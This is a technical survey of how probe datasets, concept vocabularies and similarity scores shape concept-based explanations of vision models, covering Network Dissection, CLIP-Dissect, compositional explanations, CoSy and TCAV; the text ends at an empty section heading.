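# How the choice of concepts and probe images shapes concept-based explanations of vision models

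## What concept-based explanations are and what they depend on

Concept-based explanations use everyday words to describe what parts of an image model respond to, such as buses or stripes. To produce them, an investigator runs a trained model on a separate set of labelled images and finds the label that best matches how strongly each part responds. The choice of images can change the label. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined a scene classifier, which sorts photographs by kind of place, such as bedroom or corn field. Its unit 257 was labelled a "tent" detector with one image set and a "bus" detector with another.

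People who want such explanations often did not build the model. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, designed a method for users with little or no machine-learning expertise. They tried it on a model that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, where they could compare the results with a specialist's knowledge. Researchers also use the labels. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used them to study adversarial attacks (deliberate changes to an image that make a classifier err) and to edit generated pictures.

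A wrong label matters most when someone acts on it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a hypothetical chest X-ray model that predicts pneumonia. The explanation attributes the prediction to a unit for lung opacity, but the unit actually responds to hospital-specific markings. A clinician who trusts the label will think the model has detected a sign of disease and may choose a harmful treatment. The model could still be accurate on images from the same hospitals, so its test score might not reveal the mistake.

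### From an image to activations

AlexNet, for example, is an early and much-studied classifier, described by Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. It takes in an image as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 filters across the image, each 11 pixels square, in steps of four pixels. Each filter is a pattern of weights that produces one number at every position, high where the pixels match the pattern, so its output is a map of where the pattern occurs. The next layers do the same to the previous layer's maps, and pooling steps after some of them keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood. The five filter layers are followed by two layers of 4,096 numbers each, which combine information from the whole image, and a final layer of 1,000 numbers, one for each category AlexNet learned to recognise.

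All these numbers are activations. A unit is one neuron, or one filter with its whole map (a channel), treated as a single detector. The units of the final layer have a known meaning because the designers assigned one category to each. The units of the hidden layers, which lie between the input and the final layer, have no assigned meaning. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that a score comparing a unit's label with the true category therefore works for the final layer but not for the layer before it. Unit 257 is in that next-to-last layer of its network, so there is no true category to check its label against.

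Kim and colleagues split a network at layer $l$ into two functions. The first, $f_l: \mathbb{R}^n \to \mathbb{R}^m$, turns an image of $n$ numbers into $m$ activations. The second, $h_{l,k}$, turns those activations into the score for class $k$, so the network's score for an image $x$ is $h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$. A direction is a vector $v$ with $m$ entries, and $v \cdot f_l(x)$ measures how far the activations point along it. A single neuron is a direction with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere. The concept vectors of Kim and colleagues can point in any direction, and a linear classifier learns each one by separating images of a concept from other images.

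The number of human concepts an investigator finds in a network can depend on whether they inspect single units or other directions. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new "unit" became a mixture of the old ones. The rest of the network can undo the rotation exactly, so every prediction stays the same. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. At least in that layer, then, the match with human concepts is specific to the axes that training produced.

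### What goes into a label

The probe dataset is the set of labelled images on which the investigator runs the model. These are usually not the model's training images, and Ramaswamy and colleagues observe that the choice has almost always depended on which datasets have concept labels. The concept set is the list of words from which the method can select. A concept's base rate is the share of images that contain it, which can differ greatly between datasets. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of images in Pascal and 0.5% in ADE20k, the two datasets in the unit 257 comparison. The similarity score measures how well a concept and a unit match.

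Yan and colleagues put these pieces into one formula. They treat the unit as a function $f(x)$ that gives an activation for image $x$ (for a channel, often the average or maximum of its map). They treat a concept as a function too: $c(x)$ is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the concept is present in $x$. Human annotators supply a 0 or a 1; some methods use a second model to estimate the probability. The label is then

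$$\hat{c} = \underset{c \in C}{\arg\max}\; \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f, c; D_{\text{probe}})$$

The formula selects the concept $c$ in the set $C$ whose presence best matches the unit's activation on the probe dataset $D_{\text{probe}}$. The hat on "sim" marks an estimate, because the probe dataset is a sample and the quantity of interest is the similarity over all the images the unit could receive. Yan and colleagues also derive bounds on the resulting error and give a resampling procedure to measure it.

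The model enters this formula only through $f$. The investigator chooses $C$, $D_{\text{probe}}$, the similarity score and the source of the values $c(x)$. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example that shows how much an explanation can depend on these choices. The probe dataset has six images of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit is active only on the three pets. Recall is the share of the active images that contain the concept, and precision is the share of the images containing the concept on which the unit is active. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

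| Candidate label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IoU correctly selects "pet". Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet" and "dog" the same score. If "pet" is removed from the list, IoU selects "dog", recall selects "animal", and precision leaves "dog" and "cat" tied. If "pet" stays on the list but the last three images are removed, "pet" and "animal" apply to exactly the same remaining images, so no score can separate them. The unit is the same in every case. The formula also always returns an answer, because some concept always has the highest score, however low that score is.

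Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. They deleted half of a concept's labels at random, or added enough false ones to double their number, and checked whether the score dropped, as it should in both cases. Of 18 scores and evaluation methods, five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall completely failed the test with added labels. This is a problem for a very common way to check a unit's label, which is to show people the images that activate the unit most and ask whether the word fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this method amounts to measuring recall.

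Most of the failures came from low base rates. Plain accuracy, the share of images on which unit and concept agree, is the clearest example. If a unit is active on 1% of images and a concept is present in a different 1%, they never occur together but still agree on 98% of the images.

For unit 257, the images and part of the vocabulary changed (Pascal's "bus" is "autobus" in ADE20k), while the network and the scoring method stayed the same. The X-ray mistake could arise in the same way. If the probe dataset contains opacity mainly in images from the hospital with the markings, the two concepts will score almost alike. If the concept set has no entry for hospital markings, "lung opacity" may score highest simply because no other concept in the set fits better.

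### Readable, specific, used

"This unit detects buses" can mean that the presence of a bus can be read from the activations, that the unit is specific to buses, or that the model uses the unit's response to buses when it computes its output, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

A concept is readable if a simple classifier, usually a linear probe, can predict it from the network's activations on held-out images. Readability is easy to test, but it shows little about whether the network uses the concept. An appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network takes three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$ and computes three hidden values, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. Its output is the second value, and the other two have an output weight of zero. A probe on the first hidden value recovers $i+j$ perfectly, but changing that value does not change the output.

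Specificity depends on how often a unit responds to images without the concept (false alarms) and fails to respond to images with it (misses). Gale and colleagues studied a unit in AlexNet's sixth layer for which 59 of the 60 most activating images showed Monarch butterflies, so it would usually be called a butterfly detector. But the top 60 contained about 5% of the 1,241 butterfly images, and 72 butterfly images did not activate the unit at all. More than 99% of the images above the threshold that best separated butterflies from other images did not show butterflies. They also tested three units, from three networks, with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus". Bus images activated these units more on average, but none met earlier researchers' standard for an object detector, that at least 75% of the top images share the object.

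Bau and colleagues, by contrast, report that a unit in their scene classifier tells airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, on a dataset that the network never trained on. This conflicts less with the butterfly result than it seems to, because balanced accuracy gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight, however rare airplanes are. In that dataset, airplanes fill two classes out of a thousand. If the unit's miss rate and false-alarm rate are equal, only about 1% of the images above its threshold would show an airplane, which is close to the butterfly result. Butterflies were also rare, at under 0.2% of Gale's images. Whether such a unit is "specific" therefore depends heavily on how common the concept is in the images where the label will be used.

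To find out whether the model uses something, one has to change it and see whether the output changes. Huang and Chang did this alongside probing in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025). They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes. This type of network cuts an image into patches and carries a list of activations (a token) for each patch through its layers, plus one summary token from which it computes the answer. Huang and Chang copied a token's activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the count changed accordingly.

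In the middle layers, copying the token of a single shape could flip the answer from 1 to 2, although the total count could be decoded from such tokens only weakly with probes. In the final layers, probes on these tokens decoded the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying them changed nothing. Probes on the summary token also passed 90% in the middle layers, but that token affected the answer only in the final layers. These results come from one model and 20 pairs of synthetic images, so they are better evidence that decodability and effect on the answer can differ than that they typically do. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found something similar in two larger models that handle images and text. Probes were almost perfect at every layer of both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, but intervening on a single direction had a selective effect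 in Chameleon-7B and no effect in BAGEL.

The usual way to intervene on units is to remove them. Bau and colleagues set chosen units to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one type of scene from all the others. For ski resorts, removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy over all 365 scene types barely moved, from 53.3% to 52.6%, so the effects of removal have to be measured class by class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) had already found that removing a single unit hardly affects overall accuracy but substantially lowers accuracy for a few classes.

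The ski-resort result is strong evidence that the network uses the four units, but weaker evidence for their labels (snow, mountain, house and tree). The labelling formula contains $f$, the path from image to unit, but not $h$, the path from unit to output, so improving the images, the word list or the score cannot turn a label into evidence about use. Removing a unit tests $h$, but it removes the unit's whole response, whatever its label. Switching off the "lung opacity" unit in the X-ray model would worsen its pneumonia predictions, as the label would lead one to expect, but it would worsen them in the same way if the unit responded to hospital markings instead.

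## How Network Dissection labels units, and how its concept list limits the labels

Network Dissection, published by Bau and colleagues in 2017, specifies every part of the labelling formula. The probe dataset is an image collection called Broden, and the concept set is the list of 1,197 words that comes with it. The similarity score is IoU, computed over pixels instead of whole images, so a unit gets the label "bus" only if it is active in the part of the picture where the bus is. An investigator can run the procedure on any convolutional layer (a layer whose units output maps) without training anything. Several later methods keep this scheme and replace one part of it, often the word list.

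### The images and the words

Broden combines five image collections. ADE supplies scenes, objects and object parts. Pascal-Context adds objects, Pascal-Part adds parts, OpenSurfaces covers materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset covers textures. Most labels mark exact pixels, but a scene or texture label applies to the whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

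| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| scene | 468 | 38 |
| object | 584 | 491 |
| part | 234 | 854 |
| material | 32 | 1,703 |
| texture | 47 | 140 |
| colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376. The total of 1,197 is probably lower because some words belong to more than one category.

The five collections use different vocabularies, so Bau and colleagues merged labels that share a synonym, ignoring 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also dropped distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. A pixel can still have several labels. One that Pascal-Part marks as "left front cat leg" counts as "cat", as "leg" and, if the cat is black, as "black". Because of these decisions, the method cannot label a unit as a detector of left legs or of any concept with fewer than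 10 images.

### From an activation map to a label

For each unit $k$, the procedure runs the network on all the Broden images and collects the unit's activation at every position in its activation maps. It then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Because each unit has its own threshold, weak and strong units are "active" at the same share of positions.

The maps are much coarser than the annotations. The procedure therefore enlarges each map to the size of the annotation by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring values with weighted averages. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels with label $c$, the score is

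$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Network Dissection sums the intersections and the unions over all images before dividing, so each pair of unit and concept has one intersection-over-union (IoU) score for the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the one with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label.

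Suppose a unit is active on 50,000 pixels, buses fill 200,000 pixels, and 12,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 238,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.050, so the unit counts as a bus detector. If buses fill 500,000 pixels and the overlap stays the same, the union is 538,000 pixels, the IoU is 0.022, and the unit no longer counts as a bus detector. In both cases 24% of the active pixels lie on a bus, so the label changes only because the image set contains more bus pixels.

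A unit can pass and still match its label poorly. In the passing case, 38,000 of the 50,000 pixels where the unit responds most strongly show something other than a bus, and 188,000 of the 200,000 bus pixels do not activate it.

The fixed 0.5% also limits the score, because an IoU cannot exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. In a dataset of 10 million pixels, 0.5% is 50,000 pixels. A concept that fills more than 1.25 million pixels, or 12.5% of the dataset, cannot reach an IoU of 0.04 even if every active pixel lies on it. A concept that fills fewer than 2,000 pixels, or 0.02%, cannot reach it either. This matters most for colours, because every pixel in every image is assigned one of eleven colours. One or two of the most common colours may well exceed the upper limit, in which case no unit could get them as a label.

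For other categories, Bau and colleagues sum only over images that have at least one label of the same category as $c$. The IoU for a texture uses only images with texture labels, and the IoU for "bus" uses only images with object labels. This is reasonable, since an image without texture labels may still contain textures. But the method then ranks the two scores together, although they come from different sets of images. If a unit is active on thousands of street scenes without texture labels, that activity cannot lower its score for a texture.

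Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes how many detectors they find in each network but not how the networks compare. This supports using the method to rank networks, but gives less support for the label of any single unit, because many units score close to the cut-off. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) applied the same scoring to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, and the units' best single-word labels had an average IoU of only 0.059.

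### What the list leaves out

A unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will not score well, as Bau and colleagues point out. Shape is a clear example. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) studied how many units respond to an object's outline and how many to its surface texture. They repainted photographs with textures from other images to make pairs with the same outline but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different objects. If a unit's responses agree across the pairs with the same outline, it carries information about shape.

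Islam and colleagues attributed 349 of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, to shape and 692 to texture. Network Dissection would count zero shape units in any network because Broden has no shape concepts, so they could compare only texture counts between the two methods. Network Dissection found 499 texture units in ResNet-50. Both methods found more texture units in networks that process only small patches of the image, although Network Dissection's count dropped again for the network with the smallest patches. The absolute numbers depend on the settings of both methods, so 349 is a rough estimate.

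When the concept list has no word for what a unit detects, the unit gets a related label or none. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give human descriptions alongside the procedure's labels for some units of AlexNet. People described one unit in the fourth layer as "horizontal lines", and the procedure labelled it "crosswalk". They described another as "windows", and the procedure labelled it "chequered". A crosswalk is a set of parallel lines, so the first label makes some sense, but a reader who sees only the label will expect the unit to respond to roads.

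A larger comparison with human descriptions found the worst mismatch in AlexNet's first layer. Raters wrote short phrases for the network's units, and other raters confirmed which phrases fitted. For each unit with a confirmed phrase, a third group saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and judged either the human phrase or the Network Dissection label without knowing which it was. They accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human phrases in the first layer, compared with 71% and 91% in the fifth. Bau and colleagues attribute the first-layer result to the concept list, whose colours and textures are enough to describe only a minority of the units there.

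Even the 71% is generous, because this test measures only recall: raters would have accepted "vehicle" for a unit that responds only to buses.

### Combining words with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas widened the list without collecting new annotations. They treated each concept as a binary mask of the pixels with that label and joined concepts with logical operators. "Water OR river" covers pixels with either label, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" excludes the blue ones. With 1,105 concepts there are too many formulas to try them all, so they used a beam search. At each step, the search extends its ten best formulas by one concept, computes the IoU of every result and keeps the ten best.

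"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" gives unit 106 of the scene classifier as an example. Its best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula reached 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, volleyball and tennis courts, and baseball fields, and excludes football fields and railings. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was just the concept in the list that overlapped best. Over all 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten.

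Some of that rise is automatic, because a search that allows up to ten concepts can always choose the best single concept, so the best score cannot go down. The search also selects formulas by the same IoU that then measures their quality, so a few extra terms can fit chance features of the particular images. Mu and Andreas also found that labels became more distinctive. With single concepts, only 42% of the labels in use belonged to just one unit ("pool table" went to 15 units), against 97% with three-concept formulas. They take this as a sign that units are specialised, but the evidence is weak. The 1,105 concepts allow more than a billion three-concept formulas, so two units that behave almost identically would still usually get different ones.

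Their better evidence comes from changing the input. The formula for one unit that contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole" was roughly "water that is not blue". When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and several other networks trained on the same scenes made the same mistake. Another unit contributed to "clean room" and also responded to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", though only in the network they had studied. They chose these examples by hand, so the examples show that a formula can predict behaviour, but not how often it does.

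A formula cannot supply a word missing from the concept list. Mu and Andreas examined the formulas and images of 128 units and judged that 69% detected some meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. For 28 of the 88 meaningful units, the images had something in common that the words did not express. One such unit, with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", detects vertical rails. Broden does not annotate vertical rails, so the formula lists some of the things that happen to have them. A person had to look at the images to see this, and someone who relied on the formula would not expect the unit to respond to a prison cell. For the same reason, Mu and Andreas warn against treating a missing explanation as proof that the model does not encode a concept.

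Two later papers address other limits of the search. A beam of ten can miss the best formula, and *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is certain to find it. The search splits the IoU into the contributions of pixels that belong to one concept and pixels that belong to several, and it assumes that an operator never marks a pixel that neither of its two concepts covers. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes the IoU for activations between two thresholds instead of only the top 0.5%, so a unit can have one formula for its moderate responses and another for its strongest ones. Both methods still build their labels from annotated concepts.

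### Free word lists and an image-text model

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removes the need for the annotations by using CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to measure how well words fit images. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors, and the vectors of an image and a text point in similar directions if the text suits the image. An investigator can therefore use any images and any list of words. The default list was the 20,000 most common English words.

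The method has three steps. It computes the inner product of every image vector with every word vector, which gives a table $P$ with one row per image and one column per word. It records the unit's average activation on each image. It then selects the word whose column best matches those activations. The matching score that worked best, called SoftWPMI, is

$$\mathrm{sim}(t, k) = \sum_{x} \log\big(1 + w_k(x)\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \lambda \log p(t)$$

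Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x$, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The weight $w_k(x)$ falls from 0.998 for the image that activates unit $k$ most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all other images. The last term lowers the score of words that would suit many units in the layer, such as "object".

The formula makes a unit's label depend on several things that do not affect it in Network Dissection. CLIP's probabilities for an image add up to 1 over the word list, so adding one word lowers the probability of every other word. The last term makes a unit's label depend on the other units in its layer. Only the 100 images that activate the unit most strongly count, so its weaker responses do not affect the label.

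Oikarinen and Weng kept the images fixed and measured how the word list affected the labels in the final layer of ResNet-50, where the true names are known. They used a language model to score how similar each label was to the true name, with 1 for identical meaning.

| Word list | Similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
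| 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| the 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

Longer concept lists help, but a shorter list that contains the correct names helps much more. With that list, the method found the exact name for 95% of units. This result is weak evidence of how well the method labels hidden layers, for which no such list exists. When people rated the labels for 500 randomly chosen units, they found them a good match for 65.5% of the units on average.

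The choice of score mattered just as much. With the same images and the 1,000 class names, SoftWPMI found the exact name for 95.0% of units, while plain cosine similarity found it for 15.9%. The choice of images also had a large effect.

A better score can make up for a lack of annotations. In a scene classifier, Oikarinen and Weng tested Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on the 267 final-layer units whose names are in Broden's list, using Broden's images and words for both methods. Network Dissection found the exact name for 43.8% of the units with human annotations, and CLIP-Dissect found it for 58.1% without them. Every correct name was on the list, so a complete list does not guarantee a correct label.

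CLIP-Dissect can even find a concept that is missing from the probe images. Using CIFAR-100, which contains no birds or dogs, it gave the correct species to 22 of 59 bird units and the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units, so most of these labels were wrong. It identified a detector of little blue herons from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. The IoU for herons would be zero, because no pixel shows one. But the label depends on what CLIP associates with the animals in the pictures, and looking at those pictures can't confirm it.

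CLIP-Dissect also averages each activation map, which discards where in the image the unit responded. Oikarinen and Weng say this makes low-level concepts harder to detect. They also don't expect the method to work without changes on specialised images, such as astronomical ones, which CLIP contains little information about.

### Which scores can be trusted

Because a label can be scored in many ways, researchers have to decide which scores measure its quality. Oikarinen and colleagues noticed that evaluations from 19 studies can all be written as a function of two vectors, one holding the unit's activation on each input and the other holding the concept's presence in each input. The studies differ in the function, the source of the concept values, the dataset, and whether the inputs are images, pixels or words. Two tests change only the concept values and check whether the score changes.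 The Missing Labels test deletes half of a concept's labels, and the Extra Labels test doubles their number.

If 1,000 of 100,000 images contain a concept and a unit is active on exactly those 1,000, either test halves the IoU, while accuracy stays at 0.99 or above.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units in eight settings, with vision and language models, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. To pass, the score had to fall by that much for more than 90% of the real units, and also for simulated perfect units.

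| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |

The mean activation difference compares a unit's average activation on images with and without the concept. Inverse AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. Neither measure detects labels that are too narrow.

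Randomly deleting and adding images imitates real labeling errors. A label that is too narrow ("black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats) is missing some of its images, and one that is too broad has extra images. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the second test with real broader categories, such as the class above a concept in a hierarchy, and got essentially the same results. They consider passing the tests necessary but not sufficient for a score to be good.

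To compare the scores more directly, they took units whose concept they knew, scored every pair of unit and candidate label, and measured how well each score ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67. Precision, which fails the Missing Labels test, reached 0.80, almost the same as IoU. The tests therefore detect a specific weakness, but a score with that weakness can still do well if few candidate labels are slightly too narrow.

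IoU probably performs worse than correlation because it first turns activations into "active" or "not active", which discards their strength. Network Dissection also uses the same 0.5% threshold for every unit, and it is hard to find one threshold that suits them all.

Cosine similarity did well here and very badly in CLIP-Dissect. Oikarinen and Weng suspected that it gave too much weight to images that do not activate the unit. The later paper also found that it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation. A score's quality depends on the concept values used to compute it, so a score that is reliable with human labels may fail with CLIP's raw inner products.

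The last row of the table comes from testing labels on a small sample of inputs. Some studies, especially of language models, do this because checking a label against thousands of inputs takes a lot of work. They draw half the sample from the inputs that activate the unit most and half at random. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this method with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones.

Suppose a unit is active on exactly the 0.2% of images that show poodles, and the proposed label also applies to another 0.2% that show terriers. Over the full dataset, the correlation between label and activation is about 0.71, which shows that the label is too broad. In the sample, the label fits all 25 top images, and there is about a 95% chance that none of the 25 random images shows a terrier. In that case, label and activation agree on all 50 images and the correlation is 1. Sampling the top images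 so heavily makes the correlation behave almost like recall.

### Testing a label on generated images

A free label such as "vertical rails" raises a practical problem, because there may be no images with that annotation to test it on. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, get around this by generating them. They give the label to a text-to-image model, which makes 50 or so pictures of it. They then run the network on these pictures and on a control set of ordinary photographs, and compare the unit's activations. If $A_1$ holds the activations on the generated pictures and $A_0$ those on the control photographs, one of their two scores is

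$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{a \in A_0} \sum_{b \in A_1} \mathbf{1}[a < b]}{|A_0| \cdot |A_1|}$$

One score is the share of pairs in which the generated picture activates the unit more than the control picture does. A random label should score about 0.5. The other score is the mean activation difference divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

The control set is essential because many units respond to almost anything. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) examined a unit labelled "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a road) that was active on 95.5% of pictures with a central reservation and 85.0% of pictures without one. The label came from a knowledge base of about two million classes, so a short concept list did not cause the problem. Counting the unit as active only above 40% of its maximum lowered the false alarm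 rate to 19.7%. Combining units also helped. Three units labelled "skyscraper" each responded to between 52% and 70% of pictures without skyscrapers, but all three responded together to only 29% of those pictures and to 95% of pictures with skyscrapers.

Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on final-layer units in four networks. The true class names had an average AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49. The units responded slightly more to generated pictures than to photographs of the same class, but the activations largely overlapped. Prompt wording had some effect, so the investigator also has to choose a prompt. Prompts that ask for a close-up suited objects, and general ones such as "photo of" suited scenes.

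Kopf and colleagues then compared three labelling methods on 50 units from the second-to-last layer of each of six networks. CLIP-Dissect had average AUCs between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT scored between 0.73 and 0.96, but they note that it has an advantage on this test because it searches for the annotated concepts with the highest AUC. MILAN, which trains a model to write captions for a unit's most activating images, scored between 0.44 and 0.65, close to chance.

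MILAN's result is hard to interpret because its labels include "white areas" and "similar patterns", which the image generator may be unable to draw. If so, a correct label for a unit that responds to white areas would fail the test. All the methods also scored lower in earlier layers, where simple patterns are common, possibly for the same reason. Generated images are therefore a better test of labels like "bus" than of the low-level and shape concepts that Broden lacks.

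Both of CoSy's scores, the inverse AUC and the mean activation difference, fail the Missing Labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that this is hard to avoid with generated images, because the prompt shows which images contain the concept but nobody has labelled the rest. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs and the proposed label is "poodle". If only 1% of the control photographs show a dog, the generated poodles activate the unit more strongly than at least 99% of them. The AUC is then at least 0.99, even though the label leaves out most of what the unit detects.

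Showing people the images that most activate a unit has the opposite weakness. For a unit that responds to dogs, this test would reveal that the label "poodle" is too narrow, because most of the images would show other breeds, but it would not reveal that "animal" is too broad. Generating pictures of animals would reveal that, because most of them would not show dogs. Using both tests can catch either mistake.

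## How TCAV tests a layer, and how the counterexamples change the result

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect start from a unit and look for a word that fits it. In Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, the investigator instead starts by choosing a concept, along with a class and a layer. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently the concept raises the class's score. This number depends on $h$, the path from the layer to the output, which the labelling formula leaves out. It also depends on the counterexamples, an extra set of images without the concept.

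### From example images to a score

To test how the concept "stripes" affects the class "zebra", the investigator first collects a set $P_C$ of images with stripes and a set $N$ of counterexamples, which in the basic version are random photographs. The sets can be small. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search and found "arms" more important than the other concepts. This agreed with earlier visualisations, in which the network's images of dumbbells included an arm.

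The investigator then runs the network on both sets and records the activations at layer $l$. If the layer outputs maps, all their values go into one long list, so a layer with 1,024 maps of 14 by 14 positions gives 200,704 numbers per image. A linear classifier learns a vector $v$ and a constant $b$ such that, for as many images as possible,

$$v \cdot f_l(x) + b > 0 \;\text{ if } x \in P_C, \qquad v \cdot f_l(x) + b \le 0 \;\text{ if } x \in N$$

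The vector $v$ is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points toward the concept's side. It is called the concept activation vector (CAV), or concept vector for short.

With 200,704 dimensions and perhaps a hundred images, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets of training images perfectly, even two random ones. Only its accuracy on held-out images, where guessing gives 50%, shows whether it has learned anything.

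The next step brings in the rest of the network. For each image $x$ of class $k$, the investigator computes how the class score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the concept vector:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ gives the rate at which the class score changes with each activation. Suppose a layer has only two activations and the vector for stripes is $(0.8, 0.6)$. If the gradient for one zebra photograph is $(2, -1)$, the derivative is $1.6 - 0.6 = 1.0$, and a small step towards stripes raises the zebra score. If the gradient for another is $(0.5, -1)$, the derivative is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and the same step lowers the score. The gradients differ between images because the later layers are not linear.

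The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive derivative. If the investigator has $n$ images of the class and the derivative is positive for $n_+$ of them, then

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{n_+}{n}$$

If 35 of 50 zebra images have a positive derivative, the TCAV score is 0.70. A TCAV score near 1 means that the concept raises the class score for almost every image, and a TCAV score near 0 usually means that the concept lowers the class score. A TCAV score near 0.5 means that the concept's effect has no consistent direction.

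The score depends only on the sign of each derivative. If the 35 positive derivatives are all 0.001 and the 15 negative ones are all $-5$, the score is still 0.70, although the average effect is strongly negative. A derivative of exactly zero counts as not positive, so a concept with no effect on a class scores 0, the same as a concept whose derivatives are all negative. Derivatives close to zero also make the score unstable, because a slightly different concept vector can flip their signs. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by replacing the yes-or-no count with $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. With $\alpha = 10$, a derivative of 0.01 contributes 0.54 instead of 1, and a derivative of 0.3 contributes 0.999.

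Kim and colleagues tested the method on networks whose behaviour they could check independently. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks that differed in how often a random word replaced the correct caption. A network that relies on the caption does badly on photographs without one, so accuracy on such photographs showed how much each network did so. For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores matched both patterns. When 50 people looked at heat maps of important pixels instead, they identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

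This is good evidence that the score can track what a network uses, at least when the concepts are easy to tell apart. A caption looks very different from a cucumber, but many concepts a doctor would ask about look similar and occur together.

### What the significance test rules out

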